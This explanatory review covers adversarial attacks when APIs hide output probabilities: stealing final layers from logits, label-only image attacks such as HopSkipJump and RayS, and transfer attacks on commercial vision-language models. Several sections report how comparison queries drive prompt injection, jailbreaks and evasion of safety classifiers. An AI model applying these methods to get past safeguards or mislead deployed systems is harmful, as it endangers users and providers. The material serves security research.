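Services that label images often return scores because their customers want to set their own thresholds. A photo library might accept the label "dog" at 0.6, while a medical archive might want 0.95. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked one such service, Clarifai. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that weren't true probabilities. Their attack still worked because an attacker only needs a number that changes with the input.

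Moderation services can return scores or only block content. According to OpenAI's reference, developers can run a separate moderation model on both the request and the reply, in a mode named "score" or one named "block". The names suggest that the first returns numbers and the second only stops the content. If so, a developer can receive scores from the filter even when the language model behind it returns no logprobs. An application that passed those scores on to its users would show an attacker how close each text came to being blocked.

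Spam filters and malware scanners usually reveal less, because they can act on an input without explaining the decision to its sender. Spammers can see whether a message reached an inbox they control, but they may learn nothing about messages to other recipients. A malware author may see only whether the scanner blocked a file or let it run.

Some deployed systems still reveal numerical scores. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, can write its total score into an email's header, where the recipient can read it. Websites that run a file through dozens of antivirus products report how many flagged it. That count works as a coarse score even though each product returns only a verdict.

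### Why providers withhold scores

The best-documented motive is to protect the model from copying. In 2024 two groups showed that returned probabilities reveal details of the model that produced them. The last step of a language model turns a list of internal numbers, $h$, into one logit per token:

$$z = Wh.$$

The matrix $W$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every number in $h$. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and $h$ has 2,000 numbers. Each reply then involves 50,000 logits, but only 2,000 numbers determine them. An outsider who collects the logits for many prompts will find that, after the first 2,000 sets, each new set is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens is the length of $h$, and the collected sets determine $W$ up to a change of coordinates.

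Providers returned only the top few logprobs, which did not always prevent this because some also let developers add a bias to any token's logit. An outsider could push each token in turn into the top few and read its logprob. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under 20 dollars. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under 2,000 dollars. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same property to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo's $h$ has about 4,096 numbers.

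This doesn't give an attacker the gradients needed to build an adversarial input, because those also depend on all the layers before the last one. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs to make the attack harder. The researchers had proposed defences that included removing the bias option and refusing requests that combine it with logprobs.

The 2024 attacks can't fully explain the later withdrawals, because Google introduced logprobs on Vertex AI more than a year after the attacks. OpenAI's limit was five alternatives per token in *Using logprobs* (2023) and is 20 in its current reference, on models that support the feature.

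O'Reilly's article suggests that providers hide probabilities to slow distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. The imitator learns more from each reply when the reply includes probabilities. This explanation is plausible, but it is the author's interpretation, and no provider confirms it in the documents above. A forum reply to LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* gives a more ordinary reason for the missing logprobs in Google's newer Interactions API. The reply, written as if by Google staff, says that "we" simplified the interface to return a single best answer.

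OpenAI's restriction applies to models that reason before answering. A commenter in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates it to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and guesses that the company dropped the feature because it had already been altering the numbers to conceal some tokens. There may also be a technical reason, since a final answer's probability means less when hidden reasoning has already settled the answer. But reasoning models can return logprobs, as Google's Gemini 2.5 models have done.

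None of these documents gives adversarial inputs as a reason for withholding logprobs. Any protection against such inputs therefore looks like a side effect, and a provider could reverse the restriction for commercial reasons, as Google did in 2025.

Other interfaces can also leak a score. Google reported a loss to customers who trained Gemini models further on their own data. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this loss in attacks that made the models follow planted instructions in 65% to 82% of benchmark cases.

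### What developers lose

When a system doesn't return output probabilities, developers mainly lose a measure of its confidence. In an example from OpenAI's 2023 guide, a model sorts news headlines into technology, politics, sports and art. For a headline about a tennis champion who performs with a symphony orchestra, the model answers "Art" with a probability of 97.23% and gives "Sports" 1.39%. A developer can accept answers above a chosen probability and send the rest to a person. Without the probabilities, the developer sees only "Art" and can't tell this headline from one that is plainly about painting.

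Dong recommends a similar check, which flags an answer for human review when the logprobs of the top two choices are close. In the headline example the gap is about 4.25. Bhagoji and colleagues' attack used the same gap, so a provider can't give honest developers an accurate value for this check without also giving it to attackers.

A high probability does not guarantee a correct answer. In another example from OpenAI's guide, a model is given an encyclopedia article on Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article contains enough information to answer particular questions. For a question the article only partly covers, the model answers "True" with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI therefore advises developers to test their thresholds on their own task.

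Even so, developers had built products that relied on output probabilities. One developer in the forum thread about GPT-5 had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents, but had to remove the logprobs when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. A developer using Gemini said that access had come and gone between Google's two APIs for almost a year. Developers can still ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, but this multiplies the cost of every decision.

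Another loss, according to Finlayson and colleagues, is a way for customers to detect that a provider has replaced or updated a model without telling them. Customers could do this by checking the pattern that the final layer leaves in a model's logits, which differs from one model to another.

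## What can an attacker do with only a label or a text reply?

An attacker who sees only labels can still improve an adversarial input step by step, but usually needs more queries than one who sees probabilities. On one standard image classifier, the best label-only attack of 2020 took a median of 296 queries, compared with 11 for a strong score-based attack. For language models that return only text, most of the evidence comes from a single study with small samples, in which hiding the log probabilities made a large difference on some tasks and almost none on others.

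Hiding a model's output probabilities stops the attacks that rely on them. To continue, an attacker must use labels to work out another number that improves as the input gets closer to fooling the model.

### Finding the decision boundary

One such number is the distance to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Most label-only attacks on images start with an image that the model already labels differently from the original, then move it towards the original. The starting image can look nothing like the original. It can be random noise in an untargeted attack, or a photograph of a dog if the attacker wants the label "dog".

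Let $x$ be the original cat and $\tilde{x}$ the dog. The attacker can blend them in any proportion:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\tilde{x}.$$

The blend is the cat at $\alpha = 0$ and the dog at $\alpha = 1$, so the label must change somewhere in between. A binary search finds that point by halving the interval with each query. Suppose the label changes at $\alpha = 0.3$. The attacker queries 0.5 and gets "dog", then 0.25 and gets "cat", then 0.375 and 0.3125 and gets "dog" both times. After these four queries, the attacker knows that the label changes between 0.25 and 0.3125. Ten queries narrow the interval to 1/1,024 of its original length.

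The attacker now has a misclassified image and knows how far it is from the original. If another direction leads to a boundary point closer to the original, the attack has made progress without the model ever returning a probability.

Labels are also more informative at the boundary between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Deep inside the "cat" region, the model still returns "cat" after any small change, which the attacker could have predicted. At the boundary, about half of all small random changes produce the label "dog", so each label helps the attacker estimate which way the boundary faces.

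### From random walks to estimated directions

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, a random walk along this boundary. At each step the attacker adds a little noise to the image without changing its distance from the original, then moves it slightly towards the original. If the model still gives a wrong label, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise goes back to the previous one. The attack adjusts the size of the noise so that about half of the noisy images stay misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too large for the boundary to be roughly flat across a single step.

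This works well but takes many queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed an average of about 1.2 million queries per image, measured over 20 images, before it stopped improving. The gradient-based attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were slightly smaller, with a median squared change per pixel value of $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, against $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the gradient-based attack.

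An attacker has no use for that much precision. On a scale of 0 to 255, it amounts to a typical change of 0.08, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer queries are enough to make a change almost invisible. In their example of a targeted attack, which started from an image of a Dalmatian, the image clearly looked like a tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, but the model still labelled it "Dalmatian".

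They also tried the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities. The service returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the name. They show five successes for each model. These models were harder to mislead than the usual research classifiers. Most of the perturbations typically changed pixel values by roughly 8 to 26 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, which left slightly visible noise in some images. The researchers chose the pictures themselves, so the test shows that a label-only attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often it succeeds.

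The Boundary Attack wastes information, because it throws away every step that fails. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Each round of their attack has four parts:

1. Find the boundary between the current misclassified image and the original by binary search.
2. Add many different faint noise patterns to the boundary image and record the label of each noisy copy.
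3. Add up the patterns that kept the wrong label and subtract those that brought back the correct one. The result points roughly away from the correct class.
4. Take a step in that direction, halving it until the image is misclassified, and start the next round.

The estimate in the third part is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $x_t$ is the boundary image, each $u_b$ is a random direction and $\delta$ sets the strength of the noise. The value of $\phi$ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. The formula closely resembles the NES estimator, with a plus or minus sign in place of a difference in probability. It only works near the boundary, because anywhere else all the signs are the same and the sum is an average of random noise.

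Chen and colleagues start with 100 noise patterns and increase the number in proportion to the square root of the round number. Their binary search is also much finer than one part in a thousand. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a budget with $p = \infty$, the precision set by their formula takes 35 queries per search. An attacker with 1,000 queries can complete about five rounds.

They tested the attack on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median of the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1.

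| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.091 |

The comparison puts the Boundary Attack at a disadvantage, because it was designed for straight-line distance. HopSkipJump's median perturbation was slightly above the common budget of $\epsilon = 0.05$ after 1,000 queries and well below it after 5,000. Targeted attacks needed many more queries. Even after 20,000, more than half of the images were still outside the budget, whereas the score-based NES attack took a median of 11,550 queries to finish a targeted attack with the same $\epsilon$ on a different classifier.

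These figures probably overstate how well HopSkipJump would work against a live service. With the published settings, the noise patterns change each pixel value by far less than 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can hold. If a service accepts only such files, rounding will erase the noise and all the copies will get the same label. The attacker would have to use stronger noise, which makes the estimated direction less accurate.

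### RayS and the price of hidden scores

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for whether to raise or lower each pixel value, instead of estimating a direction. It relies on an earlier finding that, when the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, successful perturbations mostly change every value by the full amount allowed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels still has $2^{150{,}528}$ possible patterns of increases and decreases, so RayS tests large blocks first.

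The attacker starts with a pattern that makes every pixel brighter and uses a binary search to find how much brightening changes the label. The attacker then reverses the pattern in one block of the image, such as the top half. If the best pattern so far changes the label when every value moves by 0.12, the attacker tries the new pattern at 0.12. If the model still returns the correct label, the new pattern is no better, and the attacker drops it after a single query. If the label is wrong, a new binary search might find that 0.09 is enough. After testing all blocks of one size, the attacker tries blocks half as large, and stops once the required change is within the budget.

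That one-query check saves most of the queries, since most reversals don't help. Rounding should also affect RayS less than HopSkipJump, because RayS changes every pixel value by the full distance rather than by a tiny amount of noise.

The next table compares RayS with two score-based attacks, whose figures come from Andriushchenko and colleagues. All the attacks were untargeted, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages and medians count only successful attacks.

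| Attack | Attacker sees | ResNet-50: average queries | Median | Success | Inception v3: average queries | Median | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Probabilities | 73 | 11 | 100% | 197 | 24 | 99.7% |
| SignHunter | Probabilities | 129 | 39 | 99.9% | 471 | 95 | 99.0% |
| RayS | Label | 574 | 296 | 99.8% | 748 | 370 | 98.9% |

Without the probabilities, an attacker needed on average about eight times as many queries as Square Attack on ResNet-50 and about four times as many on Inception v3, but eventually succeeded on nearly the same share of images. The results come from two papers that used different samples of images, so small differences mean little.

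Chen and Gu also ran HopSkipJump under these conditions and report that it succeeded on only 19.9% of images for ResNet-50. This is hard to reconcile with the median perturbation of 0.017 that Chen and colleagues report after 5,000 queries, which means the attack succeeded on at least half of their images well within a budget of 0.05. Chen and colleagues used only 100 images from ten classes, against 1,000 in the RayS test, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The settings or the implementation probably differed. The RayS result doesn't depend on which HopSkipJump figure is right, but it would be unwise to conclude from the comparison that HopSkipJump is weak.

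On models trained to resist attacks, the label-only attacker sometimes did better than attackers with more information. Chen and Gu attacked several defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with $\epsilon = 0.031$ and up to 40,000 queries per image. The table gives the remaining robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps (weights) | Square Attack (probabilities) | RayS (label) |
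|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

Against standard adversarial training, an attacker who saw the weights did only 3.4 percentage points better than one who saw only the label. The other two methods looked much more robust than they were because PGD missed many of the adversarial inputs.

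Chen and Gu's explanation is that the loss can be a poor measure of how close an image is to being misclassified. Suppose two altered images each give the correct class a probability of 0.45. In one, another class has 0.44, so the label is about to change. In the other, the remaining 0.55 is spread over many classes, so the label is not close to changing. The usual loss is the same for both because it depends only on the correct class. Losses that take account of the runner-up have other weaknesses. The distance to the boundary is a more reliable measure because it is what the attacker is trying to reduce.

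Attacks that use only the label also defeat defences that work by making probabilities useless. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network, which makes the new one so confident that the gradient of its loss nearly vanishes. This reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks, it still found adversarial inputs. Measured by squared distance, the perturbations were about 17% larger than on undistilled networks for MNIST and a little over twice as large for CIFAR-10.

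More recent work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries further. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a search like RayS, given enough queries, approaches the result of the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that needs the model's weights. The search can succeed without fully matching that result. They cite findings from SignHunter that an attack succeeds on more than 70% of images if it recovers the correct sign for the 20% to 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients.

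The attack by Liu and colleagues starts from a pattern based on the original image's mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries to compute. It then tries to keep coherent regions together, because reversing a whole block gains little if the block mixes helpful and harmful signs. They report that the attack beats earlier label-only attacks, especially when few queries are allowed, and that it also works on commercial services.

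### A substitute for the missing probability

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues instead rebuilt a score from labels so that they could keep using NES. They defined three restricted settings, all for targeted attacks. In the query-limited setting, the attacker receives all the probabilities but can send only a limited number of queries. The partial-information and label-only settings match the levels of access described earlier, except that a label-only reply may list the top few labels in order. Their example of label-only access is Google Photos, which tags a user's pictures without giving numbers.

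In the partial-information setting, the reply usually leaves out the probability of the class the attacker wants. If the original image shows a skier, "dog" won't be among the top labels. The attack therefore starts with a photograph of a dog and alternates between two steps. It moves the image closer to the skier while keeping "dog" in the reply, then uses NES to raise the probability of "dog" so that it can move closer again.

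With only a label, there is no score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues replace it by a measure of how well the wrong answer survives noise. The attacker makes many copies of the current image, adds different faint noise to each and counts how many the model labels "dog". In the simplest case, where the reply is a single label, the substitute score is

$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{\text{number of noisy copies labelled "dog"}}{\text{number of noisy copies}}.$$

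For an image just inside the "dog" region, the model might label 30 of 50 copies "dog", and for one further inside, it might label 45 that way. The score rises as the image moves away from the boundary, much as the probability would. If the image is so far inside that all 50 copies get the same label, the score stops changing, so this attack also has to stay near the boundary.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies for each score and 50 scores for each NES step, so each step took 2,500 queries. Their median query count was 54 times as high with the label alone as with the top probability, and the 50 copies account for nearly all of that increase. HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it tries a new direction with each one and lets the errors average out, rather than measuring each score precisely. Its first estimate takes 100 labels instead of 2,500.

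The median of 2.7 million queries for label-only NES is therefore a poor measure of how many queries an attacker needs today when probabilities are hidden. It comes from an early method tried on a hard task with only 100 images, whereas the tests with scores used 1,000. The noise was also only about a quarter of a step on the scale of 0 to 255, so this attack would have the same problem with ordinary image files as HopSkipJump.

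The same paper's best-known attack was on Google Cloud Vision, whose full set of labels the researchers did not know. They started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looked like a group of skiers, but the service's top label for it was "dog", with a score of 91%. "Snow" and "winter" still appeared lower in the list.

The attack in this test used the service's confidence scores, so it belongs to the partial-information setting, although people sometimes cite it as proof that labels are enough. The paper shows a single image, made with $\epsilon = 0.1$, twice the perturbation limit of the other experiments. The Boundary Attack's test on Clarifai is better evidence about labels, because the researchers withheld the scores from the attack.

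### Changing words without a ranking

The greedy attacks on text described earlier can't rank words without scores. The attacker can again start with an altered text that the model already misclassifies, then bring it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

The attacker replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms until the label changes. Suppose the original is again "The film was a delightful surprise", and "The movie was a pleasant shock" comes back as "negative" (the replies here are invented). The attacker then restores the original words one by one:

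- With "film" in place of "movie", the label is still "negative", so "film" stays.
- With "delightful" in place of "pleasant", the label returns to "positive", so the attacker undoes the change.
- With "surprise" in place of "shock", it also returns to "positive", and "shock" stays.

The result is "The film was a pleasant shock", the same sentence that the score-based attack found earlier. A long review needs more queries, both to reach the first wrong label and to restore the original words.

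Maheshwary and colleagues published an early attack of this kind in 2021. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and repeatedly alters the best of them. According to the paper, the attack needs many queries to maintain the population and easily gets stuck on a mediocre solution. Methods from 2022 and 2023 represented words as lists of numbers and estimated a gradient over those numbers, which made text attacks more like HopSkipJump. A 2024 method estimated a direction for each word in turn, so it didn't have to try every synonym.

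Guo, Zhong and colleagues say that all of these attacks settle on one word change before moving on to the next, and so can miss good combinations. Their own attack, LBA, returns to words it has already changed. It has no probabilities with which to rank the words, so it ranks them by how often a change at each position has appeared in texts that received the wrong label. The attacker can check each candidate's similarity to the original, grammar and fluency on their own computer and send only the promising ones to the target, which saves queries.

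LBA only revisits the words that its random start changed, so it can also miss a better choice elsewhere in the text. Guo, Zhong and colleagues tested it on four datasets and six models, from BERT to LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, and report that it clearly beat earlier label-only attacks when queries were scarce.

Success rate alone is a poor measure of attacks like these, because the random start already produces a wrong label and most of the remaining queries go into making the text resemble the original. An attack that uses very few queries can therefore have a high success rate and still produce nonsense. Two text attacks can be compared only if the study also reports how many words changed and whether people would still read the text the same way.

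### Asking a language model to compare two inputs

An attacker can learn more from a text reply than from a label, because the attacker can choose the question. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this to get a signal from models that return only text.

An attacker who gets only text replies can ask the model how confident it is. One test used an ordinary score-based attack on an image with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model that accepts pictures, and asked the model at each step for a confidence rating from 1 to 100. The answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to show an attacker small improvements.

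Comparisons worked better. Zhang and colleagues showed the model two versions of an image and asked which was less likely to contain the object. They had access to this model's logits, so they could check its answers. The model sometimes picked the wrong image, but only when the two were nearly equal. More often it missed an improvement, which slows the attack but doesn't misdirect it. They could then run Square Attack's random search using the model's answers instead of probabilities.

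They tried this on 57 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 queries each and a large perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 32/255$, four times the common 8/255. The attack was untargeted, and they counted it as a success if the model replied that the object was not in the picture. They also ran a version that used logprobs on the models that provided them.

| Model | Success with text only | Success with logprobs |
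|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | Not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | Not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | Not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | Not available |

On images, hiding the logprobs was an obstacle within this query budget. For the smallest Qwen model, it reduced the number of successes from 53 of 57 to 3. That model picked the first image whichever order the two were shown in, so its answers gave the attacker no information. The attack could make the Qwen and Llama models give a chosen wrong answer with logprobs but never without them, because the models couldn't handle the more complicated comparison.

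Llama 3.2 90B is the exception, because the attack with logprobs succeeded on only 6 images and the attack without them succeeded on 16. An attacker who has logprobs can always ignore them, so the worse result must come from how the researchers used them. This is a reason to treat the right-hand column as a lower limit on what logprobs make possible.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better and larger models are easier to attack in this way because they compare inputs more reliably. The Qwen results support this, but much of the rest of the table doesn't. The results for the two Llama models differ by only one image. GPT-4o mini was easier to mislead than the newer GPT-5 mini, and Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, was easier to mislead than Opus 4. With only 57 images, a result near 50% also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

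Even within the Qwen family, larger models gave the attacker more useful answers but were no easier to mislead. When the attacker could see logprobs, the 72B version was the hardest of the three to attack.

The results are different for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. Zhang and colleagues used 56 test cases and counted a success when the model carried out the malicious action. On GPT-4o, the text-only attack succeeded in 75.0% of cases and the attack with logprobs in 76.8%, a difference of one case. Without any optimisation, the rate was 23.2%. On GPT-4o mini, the text-only attack succeeded in one more case than the attack with logprobs (87.5% against 85.7%). On the Claude models, which return no logprobs, the text-only attack raised the success rate from 28.6% to 55.4% for Haiku 3.5 and from 26.8% to 62.5% for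 Sonnet 3.7.

These percentages aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers added protective instructions to GPT-4o mini and Haiku 3.5, which would otherwise have been too easy to attack. But the results show that the lack of logprobs didn't hinder the attacker much.

The study also tested 50 requests for harmful content, with up to 200 queries for each. Using text alone, the attack succeeded on all 50 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 but only 40% for the newer Sonnet 4, which is another exception to the claim that better models are easier to attack. For GPT-4.1 mini, it succeeded on 98% with text alone and 56% with logprobs. Other language models judged whether the replies were harmful, and they may have misclassified some. The success rates also depend partly on starting texts that earlier researchers had designed by hand. When the attack on Sonnet 3.5 started from random text instead,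 its success rate fell to 78%.

Logprobs probably matter less for forbidden requests because they usually give attackers only the proxy described earlier, the probability that the reply opens with words of agreement. In the image attack, they directly measure the probability the attacker wants to raise, that of "no, there is no fish". Zhang and colleagues suspect that pushing for agreement can itself trigger a model's safeguards, whereas a request to compare two texts looks harmless.

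Some models did refuse to make comparisons. GPT-4o mini consistently declined when the texts concerned harmful requests, so the attacker got no signal from it. Developers could train other models to do the same, but people have many legitimate reasons to ask a model to compare two texts or pictures, and a model that refused too readily would be less useful. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so later models may behave differently.

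A system can give an attacker useful information even when it returns less than a sentence. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack that used only whether an input was flagged had succeeded against deployed safety classifiers.

### When lost efficiency becomes protection

An attacker without scores needs more queries, so whether hiding scores protects a system depends on how many queries the attacker can send. RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images against ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries per image, so a limit that high would have made almost no difference. A limit of 100 would have stopped RayS on more than half of the images, while Square Attack, which uses scores and needed a median of 11 queries, would still have succeeded on most. The limit can be higher against targeted attacks, since HopSkipJump had finished fewer than half of its targeted images after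 20,000 queries.

Zhang and colleagues' image results fit the same pattern. With 1,000 queries, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL 72B succeeded on 27 of 57 images using text replies alone and on 47 using logprobs. More queries or a better search might close that gap, as they did for image classifiers between 2017 and 2020. Hiding the probabilities therefore helps most when the provider can also keep the number of queries low. It does not help against an attacker who can prepare the input elsewhere.

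## Can the gradients of another model stand in for the hidden ones?

The gradients of another model can often stand in for the hidden ones. An attacker can use a surrogate model's gradients to craft the adversarial input, then send the finished input to the target. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, altered photographs this way using public models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then gave 97% of them a description that resembled a different picture chosen by the researchers, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 60%. The researchers prepared the images without querying either model. Hiding output probabilities can't prevent such an attack, because the attacker never uses them. But a poor choice of surrogate can cut the success rate to a few per cent.

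### Why an input made for one model misleads another

The linear model used earlier to explain gradients also shows how closely a surrogate must resemble its target. There, an attacker who knew the sign of every weight could shift the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits by $\epsilon m n$, or 4.7 with a budget of 8/255, when 4.2 was enough to change the label. Suppose the attacker has to copy the signs from a surrogate, and all the weights are about the same size. If a share $q$ of the signs is right, the shift is

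$$(2q - 1)\,\epsilon m n,$$

because each wrong sign cancels a right one. With three quarters of the signs right, the shift is only 2.4 and the attack fails. Doubling the budget to 16/255 brings it back to 4.7. Tests of transfer often allow 16/255, and this is probably part of the reason.

Two separately trained models may agree on so many signs because they learn similar features. Any model that recognises dogs has to respond to fur, ears and muzzles, so a perturbation containing traces of these should push many models towards "dog". Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. The perturbations that failed to transfer looked like nearly uniform noise, whereas those that transferred contained recognisable details of the attacker's target image. The version of their attack that misled the surrogates most thoroughly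 was also the worst at misleading commercial models, presumably because it exploited quirks of the surrogates. The evidence is indirect, since they couldn't inspect the commercial models' features.

Attacks may also transfer because the models' decision boundaries lie in similar places. Suya and colleagues write that transfer depends on how similar the surrogate and the target are, at least near the boundaries that matter. This nearly restates the fact that attacks transfer, but it does suggest a test, because models trained on the same data should have more similar boundaries. The results, described below, were messier than expected.

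The models may also share parts. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) found that attacks transferred well between two models that answer questions about images, and attributes this to the image network they shared, ResNet-152. Li, Zhao and colleagues suspect something similar in commercial models. Their attack succeeded on 37% of images for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35% for the same model with extended reasoning. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded on 78% without reasoning and 81% with it. Reasoning would make little difference if it takes place in text and both versions process images with the same component. The providers don't publish enough detail to confirm this.

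These explanations are compatible, and two models with the same image component will also have many features in common.

### Ways to obtain a surrogate

An attacker who can query the target can train a copy of it on the labels it returns for many inputs. Hiding the probabilities doesn't rule this out, because the labels are enough. According to *Fooling Vision and Language Models*, Papernot and colleagues used black-box methods to mislead online classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

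Copying a model gets much harder as the task becomes more complex. Suya and colleagues report that the older methods fail on complex image classification. Newer ones generate their own query images, but one needs at least 4 million queries to reproduce a classifier for the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker makes these queries only once and can then use the copy to attack any number of images. The copy also doesn't have to match the target on every input, as long as the same adversarial inputs mislead both.

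It is cheaper to download a model. A common choice is CLIP, which learned from images and their captions and turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* used CLIP and a similar model named BLIP to attack open models that write text about images, among them LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The attacker chooses a picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ that shows what the target should "see", then solves

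$$\max_{x'} \; \cos\left(f(x'), f(x_{\text{tar}})\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $f$ is the surrogate's embedding and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. The attacker has the surrogate's weights, so PGD can solve this directly.

Attackers can also use an ensemble of surrogates and average their losses. Averaging favours changes that affect all the models over those that exploit a quirk of one. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced their ensemble of three CLIP models with a single one, their success rates fell by about 40%.

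### Choosing the wrong answer

Untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones because the surrogate and the target don't have to make the same error. If an attacker alters a photo of a cat until the surrogate classifies it as a dog, and the target then classifies it as a fox, the attack has succeeded unless the attacker specifically needed "dog".

Most early demonstrations were therefore untargeted. *Fooling Vision and Language Models* credits Liu and colleagues with showing that targeted examples made on a single image classifier don't transfer easily, although the same group succeeded with both targeted and untargeted attacks on Clarifai's commercial service.

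Targeted transfer attacks were difficult partly because researchers usually ran them for only about 40 steps. When Suya and colleagues let one such attack run longer against an image classifier, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. An attacker might easily stop too early, because the altered images misled the surrogate models almost immediately, long before they misled the target.

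Running the attack for longer doesn't always help, however. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, untargeted success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising. An attacker with no access to the target can't tell whether more steps will help, but one who can send even a few queries can find out by testing images from different stages of the run.

### Commercial vision-language models

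Li, Zhao and colleagues used a modified version of the embedding method on commercial models that accept pictures. At each step, they cropped the image at random before comparing it with the target picture, which forced recognisable details into many parts of the image. The table gives the success rate of their method, M-Attack, on 100 pairs of pictures at three perturbation budgets.

| Model | $\epsilon = 4/255$ | $\epsilon = 8/255$ | $\epsilon = 16/255$ |
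|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |

At the largest budget, M-Attack also succeeded on 95% of images for GPT-4.5 and 94% for o1. The paper's title gives a success rate of over 90%, which holds for these OpenAI models but not for Google's or Anthropic's.

The criterion for success was lenient. The researchers had each commercial model describe both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success, although the judge's instructions define scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as descriptions that share a general theme but differ in content. In a larger test with 1,000 images, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 0.8. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 19.4%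 at 0.3 and 5.5% at 0.5.

Still, an older attack with the same budget and judging scored between 0% and 2%. The lenient threshold therefore rarely passed descriptions of unrelated pictures, and it doesn't explain M-Attack's higher score. M-Attack changed GPT-4o's description of the image in most cases, though often not in every detail.

Zhao and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated the test on models from 2026 and added an improved attack, M-Attack-V2. They had noticed that the gradients from two overlapping crops were almost at right angles to each other. Their explanation is that these models cut an image into fixed square patches, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from $K$ crops at each step. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient from one crop and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between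 the parts that differ from crop to crop, the variance of the average is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

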